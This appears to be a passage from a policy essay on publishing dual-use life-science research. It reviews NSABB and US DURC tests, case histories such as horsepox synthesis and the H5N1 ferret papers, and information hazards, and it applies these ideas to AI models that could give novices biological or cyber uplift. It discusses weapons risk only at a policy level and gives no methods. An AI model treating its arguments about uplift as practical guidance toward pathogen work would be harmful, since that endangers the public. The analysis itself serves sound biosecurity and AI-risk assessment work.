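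It is also unclear who should decide what counts as "readily accessible", and to whom it must be accessible. The board said that individuals might disagree and that evidence and relevant expertise should inform the judgement. It wanted research institutions to keep making most decisions about communication, guided by principles from wider national and international discussions. But scientists at a well-equipped university are likely to overestimate what outsiders can do, because the equipment they use every day seems ordinary to them. They also have an interest in publishing, which gives them a reason to make the opposite error. The board offered no test that could settle a disagreement, such as a trial with people of a stated skill level.

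### How later policies worded the tests

Later US policies used related tests, mainly to decide which research the government should fund or oversee. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (January 2017) defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is both likely to be highly transmissible and capable of uncontrollable spread, and likely to be highly virulent.

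The health department (HHS) adopted the same definition in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), along with eight criteria for funding work on enhanced pathogens. Reviewers recommend against funding any project that does not meet all eight. One criterion is that no feasible, equally effective alternative would answer the same scientific question at less risk. The NSABB's 2012 procedure has no separate step for this, though the board suggested looking for safer approaches early in a project.

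The 2017 definition does not mention how skilled an attacker would have to be. This makes sense for a policy that also covers accidents, because a virus that only three laboratories could make might still escape from one of them.

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) rewrote both tests. It replaced "directly misapplied" with misapplied "with no, or only minor, modification", and required a "significant" threat where the 2007 definition had required only a threat. It also finally explained "reasonably anticipated". Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need high confidence, but outcomes that are technically possible yet highly unlikely don't count. For pandemic pathogens, the policy dropped "highly" from both conditions and required only "moderate to severe" disease, so it could cover more pathogens.

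The 2024 policy's main DURC category also depended on lists. Research had to meet the definition and involve both a listed agent and one of nine listed outcomes. The policy encouraged scientists to watch for similar risks elsewhere, but a dangerous result with an unlisted agent could fall outside the category. The US Government's July 2026 policy, which replaced it, moved away from lists of agents. It covers research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, which are close to the NSABB's 2007 categories. The consequences can include an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. The policy contains no test for AI models, but it sets up a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy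 calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

### Applying the four attributes to a model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that helps novices troubleshoot laboratory work. When a user describes a failed experiment, the model identifies the likely mistake and suggests what to try next. It does not design new viruses, and the developer has not yet added safeguards. The table rewords the NSABB's attributes for this model and for a similar one that helps novices with cyberattacks.

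| Attribute | Laboratory model | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious added danger | Could the people it helps cause substantial harm, even with agents that already exist? | Could they disrupt services that large populations depend on? |
| Near-term harm | As in 2012 | Could they attack before defenders patch the flaw? |
| Weak countermeasures | As in 2012, but for every agent with which the model could help | Can defenders find and patch flaws as fast as attackers find them? |
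| Easy misuse | What would a novice with the model still lack, and how much less is that than at the baseline? | The same, but materials hardly matter |

The test of near-term harm applies directly to AI models, but how far ahead a reviewer should look depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the review next year. With an open-weight model, the reviewer also has to consider people who will use it years later, perhaps with better laboratory equipment.

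The question of countermeasures also applies to AI, but it covers more agents. The board could ask whether the world had enough vaccines and drugs for bird flu. A troubleshooting model may help with many agents, and good defences against one don't make up for having none against another. The reviewer should also keep countermeasures separate from the model's own safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous requests makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't help people who are already infected.

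The attribute "serious added danger" needs new wording because an AI model does not make any virus more dangerous, and a reviewer using the 2012 wording would have to conclude that the attribute was absent. But the model might enable many more people to work with agents that are already dangerous, so the reviewer should consider the harm those people could do.

The test for easy misuse needs the most change, because the model may supply the "additional information" and some of the skill. Reviewers who judge a paper and the model separately may clear the paper because it needs an expert and the model because it contains no dangerous method, although a novice with both might succeed. They therefore have to consider the model together with everything else the novice can get. The 2024 wording has the same problem, because a modification that is major for a novice working alone may be minor for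 one with a good assistant.

The model does not supply equipment or materials, so reviewers should judge access to these separately from expertise. They also need evidence about what novices can do with the model's help. The trial with AI models from mid-2025 found no significant difference between novices with and without AI, so those models would not have met the reworded test, but a newer model would need its own trial.

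If the model did not meet all the conditions for the pause, perhaps because the materials were hard to get, the reviewer would then consider its benefits. These could be large, since students, hospital laboratories and vaccine researchers all need help with failed experiments. The reviewer could then apply the 2017 criterion about safer alternatives. If most of the benefit came from professional laboratories, the developer could limit detailed troubleshooting of work with dangerous agents to users it had checked, which would keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk.

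### Where cyber misuse differs

An attacker with a computer and an internet connection already has most of the materials for a cyberattack. Ease of misuse then depends almost entirely on information and expertise, which a model can supply. Judged by ease of misuse alone, a cyber model would look more worrying than a laboratory model of similar ability.

Countermeasures, however, can be faster in software than in biology. A new vaccine needs trials and factories, whereas a software company can sometimes write a patch in days and send it to every customer at almost no cost. Whether this is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers can build a working attack. Suppose a flaw becomes public today, the patch is ready in 5 days, and 90% of the affected machines have it after 30. A novice who needs 40 days to build an attack will find at most a tenth of the machines still vulnerable. If a model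 cuts the 40 days to 2, the novice can attack before the patch is ready, when all the machines are vulnerable. If the same model also helps the company deliver the patch to nearly every machine within a day, most of the attacker's advantage disappears.

For software, then, a reviewer can't judge near-term harm and countermeasures separately, because the harm depends on whether the attack or the patch comes first. Delay is also more practical than it was for the bird flu papers. The 2007 checklist allowed authors to wait for a "clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", and a patch that most users have installed is a much clearer endpoint than adequate preparation for a pandemic.

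Waiting for a patch works best for a single flaw. A model released after one flaw is patched can still be used to find others, including some in old hospital equipment or industrial controls that nobody updates. A developer could give defenders early access so they can fix as much as possible before the release, but the reviewer would still have to estimate how many serious flaws would remain and how quickly novices with the model could find them.

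## When dangerous information is already public

Authors and editors often answer worries about misuse by pointing out that the information is already public. This can be a strong argument. If attackers can find the information anyway, publishing it doesn't help them, and withholding it only hurts defenders. Vaccine researchers and food inspectors learn largely from open publications and may never look for a danger that nobody has described to them.

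In the formula for marginal risk, the claim is that publication does not change N, p or h, so ΔE[H] is zero. The argument is appealing largely because a reviewer who accepts it no longer has to estimate any of the three. But it requires all three to stay the same, and a paper that teaches attackers no new method can still increase the number of attempts if it persuades more people that a known method is worth trying.

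Scientists and officials have made some version of this argument about four well-known papers.

### Poliovirus, 2002

In 2002, Cello, Paul and Wimmer reported in *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from any live virus. The NSABB did not yet exist, and journal editors did not issue their statement on security until 2003, so the journal decided whether to publish.

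Experts had little reason to be surprised. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) recounts that scientists had worked out the virus's genetic sequence in 1981 and soon showed that a DNA copy of it was infectious. Anyone with a sample could also grow more of the virus. The experiment still changed the policy debate, because it showed that guarding samples was no longer enough to keep people from obtaining a virus. The biology was public, but its practical consequence was not widely understood, and defenders arguably gained more from learning it than attackers did.

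The paper also left out part of the method that an imitator would need. Drawing on Kathleen Vogel's interviews with the team, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that one crucial step, among the hardest in the experiment, depended on craft skills that were not evident from the published protocols.

### The milk supply, 2005

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University built a mathematical model of what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the American milk supply. They calculated that potentially lethal doses could reach about 568,000 people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gave their paper the security review that many journals had promised in 2003, and planned to publish it in May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, asked the journal not to publish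 it, calling it a "road map for terrorists".

The journal waited about a month and then published the paper without substantive changes (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, and the two researchers said that much of the information was readily available on the internet. Granting the request for secrecy would have protected little by then, because journalists had advance copies and Wein had summarised the findings in the *New York Times*.

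Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association objected to this reasoning in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. He said that people who claim terrorists already know all this are thinking only of organised terrorists. The threat, he argued, also includes disturbed or misguided individuals who copy what they see in the news, and more than 500 newspapers had carried the story.

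Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons researcher writing in the same volume, thought that both sides had overrated the public information. Wein had mentioned a manual on jihadist websites. Leitenberg obtained it and found it fairly good, because it was compiled from scientific papers. But it was useless without laboratory skill and a long list of equipment, and anyone with both would not need it. He also found the model's estimates so uncertain that the true death toll could be a billionth of the figure given.

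In hindsight, the dispute over whether the information was public distracted people from whether it was right. An inaccurate model is less useful to defenders. One of this model's two main recommendations was to strengthen pasteurisation, and dairy companies had already done much of that. Officials told the academy about the improvements before publication, but the academy printed the original estimates anyway. Secrecy also contributed to the errors. According to Detlefsen, the studies of how pasteurisation affects the toxin in milk were not public, so Wein had relied on research on other foods.

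### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

In October 2005, *Science* and *Nature* published two papers on the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Researchers had completed its genetic sequence and rebuilt the virus to study why it was so lethal. *Science* had already consulted senior federal health officials, who favoured publication. At the last minute, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the NSABB also review the work, and the board unanimously endorsed publication. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, maintained that the journal could and would have published whatever the board decided, because federal policy did not restrict unclassified research.

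Two agency heads, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), publicly defended the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They wrote that the techniques were "not new" and were accessible to anyone with the "will and means" to do similar experiments. This was true of the techniques, but the complete sequence was new, as was the evidence about which genes made the virus deadly. Almost no one had both the will and the means, so the argument did little to show what a less capable attacker might gain.

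The benefits made a much better case for publication. Fauci and Gerberding expected the results to help scientists recognise dangerous changes in the bird flu then spreading in Asia. Thirteen years later, in *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) credited the reconstruction with important insights into how influenza spreads and causes disease. The NSABB itself became warier of this kind of work, and in 2007 it listed bringing back an extinct pathogen among the categories of research that deserve special care.

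### Horsepox, 2017–18

David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not a significant disease in people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which was eradicated by 1980 and which only two laboratories may officially keep. When news of the work came out in 2017, critics feared that the same approach could bring smallpox back.

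Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the manuscript at the researchers' request. The dual-use committee of PLOS, the journal's publisher, also reviewed it and concluded that the study "did not provide new information specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, although scientists and public health experts had written to PLOS to object. In October, another PLOS journal printed four opinion pieces on the decision, which Coyne introduced in *Horsepox* (2018).

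Thiel, the paper's academic editor, wrote in one of them that other scientists had already reported every individual step. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that nobody had published the synthesis of any virus in this family before. The paper explained in a single document how the team had dealt with the difficulties. Inglesby quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist, who said that the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do".

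In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) argued in their own defence that talented scientists do not need a blueprint and that other people could not use one, because the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and scarce facilities. Leitenberg had said much the same about the jihadist manual. Both defences assume that nobody has enough skill to use the instructions but too little to do without them. Endy's remark suggests that he, an expert in a neighbouring field, was one such person.

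The benefits were also doubtful. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have shared its own horsepox strain, and that the team could have studied the vaccine without publishing its method for making the virus. Withholding the method would have done defenders little harm. The committee never published its deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighed these points.

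The committee cited earlier syntheses of other viruses, including influenza and polio, to show that the methods were known. Defenders of those earlier papers had said that they added little, and by 2018 the papers were part of the case that the next one added little too. A reviewer who compares each paper only with the existing literature will not notice how much the literature has advanced over time.

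### Six meanings of "public"

People in these disputes often agreed about the facts but meant different things by "public". The lock-picking handbook from the earlier library example shows how many meanings the word has.

| Meaning | When information is public in this sense | The handbook |
|---|---|---|
| It exists somewhere | An outsider could in principle get a copy | A national archive holds one |
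| People can find it | Someone who looks will come across it in a reasonable time | The library catalogue lists it under "locks" |
| People can understand it | The person who finds it can follow it | It is written for beginners |
| Someone has assembled it | The parts are together and in order | It replaces a dozen magazine articles |
| Someone has shown that it works | A credible person has done it and said so | The author has opened this make of lock |
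| People know it is worth trying | Potential attackers think of it as an option | Burglars have heard that picking beats breaking a window |

The steps of a method can be public before anyone has shown that they work together. Horsepox is the clearest case. Thiel was right that the steps were already in print, but Inglesby was also right that nobody had combined them for this family of viruses and shown that they worked.

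In "Information Hazards" (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these problems a general name and defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues apply this definition to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). The information need not have been secret. Lewis and colleagues measure the danger by how much the information adds to what is already *widely* available, so spreading information that is public but hard to find can still be hazardous.

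They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Suppose it needs five pieces of information, all of them in print. An attacker has a 90% chance of finding and recognising each of four pieces, but only a 5% chance with the fifth, which is buried in an old paper on another subject. The chance of getting all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. A review article that points out the fifth piece raises this to 66% without disclosing anything new. If two pieces were that obscure, pointing out one of them would raise the chance only from 0.2% to 3.6%. Pointing out the hardest piece to find therefore adds the most risk, and pointing out any one piece adds less risk while the attacker is still unlikely to find the others.

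A published success also helps attackers by showing that the method works. Without that proof, someone who suspects that a project is impossible may not spend a year on it, and someone whose experiment fails doesn't know whether to blame the method or their own technique. This is why Inglesby rejected the idea that proving horsepox synthesis possible was itself a benefit. He argued that by that reasoning, scientists could create a new pandemic risk in order to show that it exists.

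Drawing attention to a dangerous idea can also increase risk, even when people in some sense already knew the idea. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, observed that anyone familiar with synthetic biology knew that making large poxviruses was feasible. Most other people would never have made that connection without the news reports about horsepox. Esvelt deliberately gave no citations for the other public hazards mentioned in the article.

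The best-known evidence for this effect comes from al-Qaeda. In a message dated 15 April 1999 and later captured in Afghanistan, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easily people could make them. Lewis and colleagues give the older example of Japan, which took the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful.

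Al-Zawahiri's message is a single piece of evidence, and it concerns public warnings, not scientific papers. It also doesn't show that attention was enough. At one al-Qaeda site, American and allied forces found journal articles on botulinum toxin and other agents that a Pakistani scientist had copied for the group. But Leitenberg saw no indication that anyone there had begun laboratory work on the toxin. The warnings seem to have raised N but done little to raise p.

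Even so, the message is a problem for people who defend publication by announcing that anybody could do the experiment, because al-Zawahiri had heard roughly that. It is just as much a problem for an AI company that announces its model might help novices make a biological weapon. The company may still be right to say so, since outsiders can't judge its safeguards otherwise, but it can do this without saying which kind of attack its testers found easiest.

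### What a model adds to public text

Even if a developer is right that a model trained on public text gives away no secrets, this shows only that the information already exists somewhere. The model can still make it more public in most other senses of the word.

An AI model can find information for a novice who doesn't know the name of a technique and can only describe the problem in ordinary words. It can also combine material from dozens of papers and explain it at the user's level. Its ability to sort good instructions from bad may be important too. Leitenberg judged nearly all the instructions on the internet for making botulinum toxin to be useless, so a novice with a search engine had a good chance of following the wrong ones. A model that repeated the bad instructions would leave the attacker worse off.

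When a user describes a failed experiment and a model works out what went wrong, the diagnosis isn't already public, because it depends on what that user did. Textbooks may cover the general principles, but the user would still have to work out which ones apply to the failure.

If a safeguard checks answers one at a time and allows any that appear in a textbook, it will also allow a hundred answers that together make a plan. Refusing everything related to the subject would mostly inconvenience students. A developer could let the model answer general questions freely and apply stricter checks when a user asks it to combine steps or troubleshoot a dangerous experiment, although these requests are not always easy to tell apart from general questions.

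The risk also depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. If they are few and sophisticated, Lewis and colleagues think it fairly safe to share information that is easy to discover, because such attackers probably have it or will soon find it. If they are numerous and unsophisticated, many of them will fail to make even an easy discovery on their own. AI companies mostly write their biological thresholds with novices in mind, so the "already public" argument is weakest for the attackers those thresholds address.

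### The sceptics' case in 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence then available and concluded that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with access to the internet. Trials that included an internet-only group had found no statistically significant advantage for people with access to a model. The review also quoted a US government commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that the models of the time did not significantly increase the risk because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet.

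The commission's conclusion doesn't follow from its reason. A good tutor also teaches students little that they couldn't find in the library, yet some of them pass because of the tutor. Peppin and colleagues did better to ask whether a model gives people more than they can already *easily* get, and they relied on experiments for the answer. Their second argument, that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, would hold even if a model explained theory very well.

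The claim about information rested on experiments with models such as GPT-4. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most of the expert virologists who took a written troubleshooting test, so it is hard to maintain that a model like o3 offers only what a search engine does. The argument about laboratory skill has held up better, at least for the novices and models in the mid-2025 trial.

The "already public" argument never applied to the other kind of AI in the review, biological design tools, because they can propose proteins that nobody has made before. Peppin and colleagues considered these tools a limited danger for other reasons. The tools were unreliable, good training data was scarce, and using the results took expertise. All of these limits can change as the technology improves, and the line between design tools and general models is already less clear. One project in Anthropic's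 September 2026 report involved both Claude and the redesign of toxins.

Peppin and colleagues called the danger a future risk and wanted new models tested as they appeared. Their review is best read as a judgement on the models of 2023 and 2024.

### The comparison that survives

There is a version of the argument that avoids these problems. Instead of asking whether the information is available, a reviewer asks what the same person could achieve, with the same time and money, with and without the model:

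U = P(success | person, time, money, model) − P(success | person, time, money, no model)

U is the difference between a person's chance of success with the model and without it, when the person can use everything else that is public in both cases. If U is close to zero, the developer can justifiably say that the model adds almost nothing to that chance. An experiment can therefore test the claim that a model adds little because the information is already public.

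Holding time and money constant matters because someone with enough of both can acquire almost any published knowledge. Suppose a novice with six months and $20,000 has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project without a model and a 3% chance with one. Given three years, the same novice would reach 3% without it. A developer who says the novice could have learned it all anyway is comparing a six-month attempt with a three-year one, and many people would give up long before three years had passed. Trained people can save time too, as with the grant application that Claude drafted in about an hour.

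The reviewer should make the same comparison for defenders. Alberts said that the milk paper gave terrorists no new information and would also inform the nation's defences. Both claims can be true if terrorists search for weaknesses and officials don't, but somebody has to show that they do. Likewise, a developer who says that a model gives attackers nothing beyond what is on the internet but will transform vaccine research has to explain why the same help is worth so much more to researchers than to attackers. One possible explanation is that a vaccine laboratory already has the equipment and trained staff to use the model's advice, while a novice attacker does not.

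The result also goes out of date, which matters most for open-weight models. Lewis and colleagues point out that information becomes more hazardous as the technology it depends on gets cheaper, so $20,000 may buy much more in five years.

The comparison cannot measure whether a model would suggest the project to someone who had not thought of it, because everyone in both groups already knows that the project is worth trying. Al-Zawahiri said his group had learned from its enemies that such a project was worth trying. To measure this effect, a developer has to test what the model says to users who have a grievance but no plan.

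## Why the US biosecurity board reversed itself on the bird flu papers

In November 2011, the NSABB for the first time advised journals to hold back parts of papers, in this case two on bird flu. It reversed its advice four months later. No other case shows in such detail how experts weighed a publication's benefit to attackers against its benefit to everyone else.

### Two experiments and a unanimous warning

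The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. NIH paid two teams to find out, one under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both worked with ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier's team produced a form of H5N1 that spread between ferrets through the air. Kawaoka's team got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus.

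The board member Susan Ehrlich recounts in *H5N1* (2014) that the NSABB became involved only after White House security staff saw the finished manuscripts. Over more than five weeks, members exchanged hundreds of emails and held over 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They then agreed unanimously that the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would get those details privately.

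The board gave its reasons in an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It judged that the possible harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication. One member, Arturo Casadevall, had been uneasy about cutting anything from a scientific paper, but he became convinced that the work was too easy to repeat. The board also worried that more laboratories would take up the work and have accidents, although *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern at first.

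The board was weighing what the papers' details would add to their main conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. That conclusion was enough to warn the world. The board thought the details would help an attacker a lot, and that withholding them would do defenders little harm as long as approved scientists could still get them. But nobody had built a system to give those scientists access. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, the editors of *Science* said their response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for one.

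### The objections and the Geneva meeting

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that scientific papers exist so that others can repeat the work, and that a list of approved readers would shut out unknown scientists with fresh ideas. He also argued that results in ferrets could not show how the virus would spread among people, so the paper would enable nothing "except more experiments". This objection lowers the estimates of both harm and benefit, since health officials wanted the details because they might apply to people. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman wrote in *Science versus Spin* (2012) that some supporters of publication overlooked this, arguing both that H5N1 was not especially dangerous and that publishing the papers was crucial to preventing a terrible pandemic.

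In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop the most contentious experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Meanwhile, the journals held back the papers.

The 22 people at the WHO meeting in Geneva that February, most of them flu researchers, preferred to publish the papers in full once officials had explained the work to the public and reviewed its safety. They rejected redaction for these two papers, partly because they saw no way to quickly set up secure access to the removed details. Some also said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out those details, because the methods were not new. This is a good reason to think that redaction would not stop a flu specialist, but it does not show that redaction would be useless against someone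 less skilled. The meeting's published report does not distinguish between the two.

### What changed by March

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB (2012) said that additional information had changed its "risk/benefit calculation". Some of what the members heard concerned the risk or the benefit, and some concerned only what was practical.

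The best-known change concerned how deadly Fouchier's virus was. In September 2011, a conference newspaper had quoted him as saying that it spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and *New Scientist* had reported that it killed ferrets in separate cages. Sandman found no sign that Fouchier or his institution had publicly disputed either report in the following months. At a public meeting on 29 February, Fouchier said that the virus spread less well than seasonal flu and did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that the virus had spread to three of four ferrets in a neighbouring cage and, in a second round, to two of two. It also reports that of eight ferrets infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died, while six others died after receiving very high doses directly into their lungs.

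This corrected a misunderstanding that even specialists had shared. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both projects, recalled in CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) that most participants in Geneva had thought all the infected ferrets died. But he told Cohen that the change had much more to do with understanding the old data than with new data. Seven board members whom *Science* contacted said that, at first sight, the clarifications did not change their views.

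The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. The majority thought these data made the papers more useful, because officials could look for the same changes in natural viruses. Lewis and colleagues note that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not all in the same one. A warning was more useful if natural viruses were already partway to that combination, but the paper was no less useful to an attacker, who would otherwise have to wait for the combination to arise naturally or find it alone.

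Outsiders cannot judge the third new element, a classified security briefing, which the majority did not cite in any of its published findings. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, called the briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that it left out rogue scientists and the risk that careless researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. CIDRAP News is published by Osterholm's own research centre, but it also reported the government's reply. In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), the NIH official Amy Patterson said many members had found the briefing thorough and helpful.

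The members also heard that secrecy could damage relations with other countries. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO member states had agreed on a framework for sharing flu samples and the benefits of research on them. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could see redaction as the United States withholding information that might protect them. If they stopped sending samples in response, surveillance would suffer whether or not the two papers were dangerous.

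Finally, selective sharing, the option the board had chosen in November, was no longer available. NIH director Francis Collins told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up quickly. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp (*One Study, Two Paths*, 2012) that no agency was willing to take on the job. The members had to choose between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it.

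### Why the votes are hard to interpret

Losing an option can change a vote without changing anyone's mind about the risk. Suppose a member scores the options for Fouchier's paper as follows, in invented units:

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Publish the conclusions and share the details privately | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Do not publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

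This member votes for private sharing in November and, once that option is gone, for full publication in March. A colleague who puts the harm of full publication at 12 but agrees about everything else also votes for private sharing in November, then votes against publication in March. So a unanimous board could have split even if nobody had learned anything in between.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the members did learn things, but accounts of the meeting disagree about how much each factor mattered. The World's *Research deadly bird flu virus should be published uncensored US panel says* (2016) cites a *Washington Post* report that the members were swayed because the papers gave no step-by-step directions and would help officials spot dangerous strains. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who opposed the research, told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends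 Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that the decision was practical, since much of the information was already out and the rest would probably leak. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. He and several others would have preferred controlled access.

The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the board had first overestimated what attackers would gain. The November vote also does not prove that 23 experts thought the papers too dangerous to publish under any conditions, because they were voting for an option that did not exist.

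### "Immediately enabling"

The board's general rule was to support open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk to the public, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. Members called information that met the first condition "immediately enabling." NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how the two sides applied that condition to Fouchier's paper.

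| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the altered virus? | It does not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air | It spreads through the air and appears as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from |
| Does the paper enable misuse soon? | No, as written | Yes, as written |
| Would publication help surveillance? | It may, though researchers still have to validate the idea | It may, but probably not fully in the near term |

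Both sides had read the same results, but they disagreed partly because they compared the virus with different things. The majority compared it with a hypothetical virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne, and it fell short because it made ferrets only mildly ill. The minority compared it with ordinary H5N1. David Relman, who voted against publication, said he had seen no convincing data that the altered virus was any less virulent than its natural parent. Fouchier said that H5N1 was highly pathogenic in chickens but not in mammals. If ordinary H5N1 also tends to cause only mild illness in ferrets, yet kills many of the people known to catch it, then mild illness in ferrets is weak evidence that the altered virus would be mild in people.

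The experiments were too small to settle the matter. No deaths among eight ferrets is statistically compatible with a true death rate as high as 31%. The Geneva participants had noted that both teams designed their studies to prove a principle, not to measure how pathogenic the viruses were or how well they spread.

Experts also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was in people. The virologist Peter Palese thought the official fatality rate of about 59% was too high because it left out mild cases, while Osterholm and a colleague defended it. If ten mild infections went uncounted for every confirmed case, the rate would fall to about 5%. A virus that infected a billion people at that rate would kill 50 million, about as many as the 1918 flu. The dispute therefore mattered less than its intensity suggested, unless the virus also became much milder as it adapted to people.

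The second disagreement was over who could use the paper. Osterholm's letter of complaint to NIH quoted an unnamed flu virologist on this question. In the extracts in Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012), the virologist wrote that only a handful of laboratories could have done the original experiment, but that many could make the virus far more quickly and cheaply once Fouchier published the results. The virologist took no position on the best policy.

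This is a clear statement of marginal uplift. It also explains how a paper without step-by-step directions could enable misuse, since a trained virologist may lack only the knowledge of what to make. The board had not said how skilled an attacker it had in mind, though the four attributes it published later that year took expertise into account.

The members were also poorly placed to judge how much skill the work took. Kathleen Vogel, who had interviewed the poliovirus team, found in the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* that the board had relied on the manuscripts and on talks with the two lead scientists. It had not visited the laboratories or held in-depth interviews with the people who did the experiments, so it could not assess their tacit knowledge. Members disagreed about whether the work was easy to repeat, and both sides were partly guessing.

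The minority considered Kawaoka's paper less enabling because his team had used less virulent strains, and every member present voted to publish it. The members applied the same test to both papers under the same pressure, and they agreed when the facts about the danger were clearer.

Even the majority thought that some details beyond those in Fouchier's manuscript were too dangerous to publish. Fouchier had told the meeting about a result that was not in the manuscript, and Osterholm thought it deserved its own review. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), the board said the paper should not include any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne.

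### Whether surveillance could use the details

The majority hoped that the mutation data would help officials recognise dangerous strains in animals and people, judge the risk from them and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so focusing on these mutations could distract officials from more important changes. They also pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

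The minority's second objection is the stronger one. The data helps defenders only if somebody samples the right flock, a laboratory sequences the sample in time, a scientist recognises the danger and a government acts. Suppose the chance of timely sampling is 20%, timely sequencing 50% and government action 50%. Even if the papers let scientists recognise the danger every time, the warning would work in only 5% of cases. Help with one stage does little for defenders when the other stages are weak, and the same is true for attackers.

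When Osterholm asked officials at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health, they generally told him that without major new resources, the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in most of the affected countries. He complained that nobody from either body had spoken to the board. Patterson replied that an official from the US Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented that expertise. The WHO participants had also agreed that the data would be valuable for surveillance. But data can be valuable in principle even if few countries are able to use them, and the board's findings include no estimate of how many could.

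### Who was in the room

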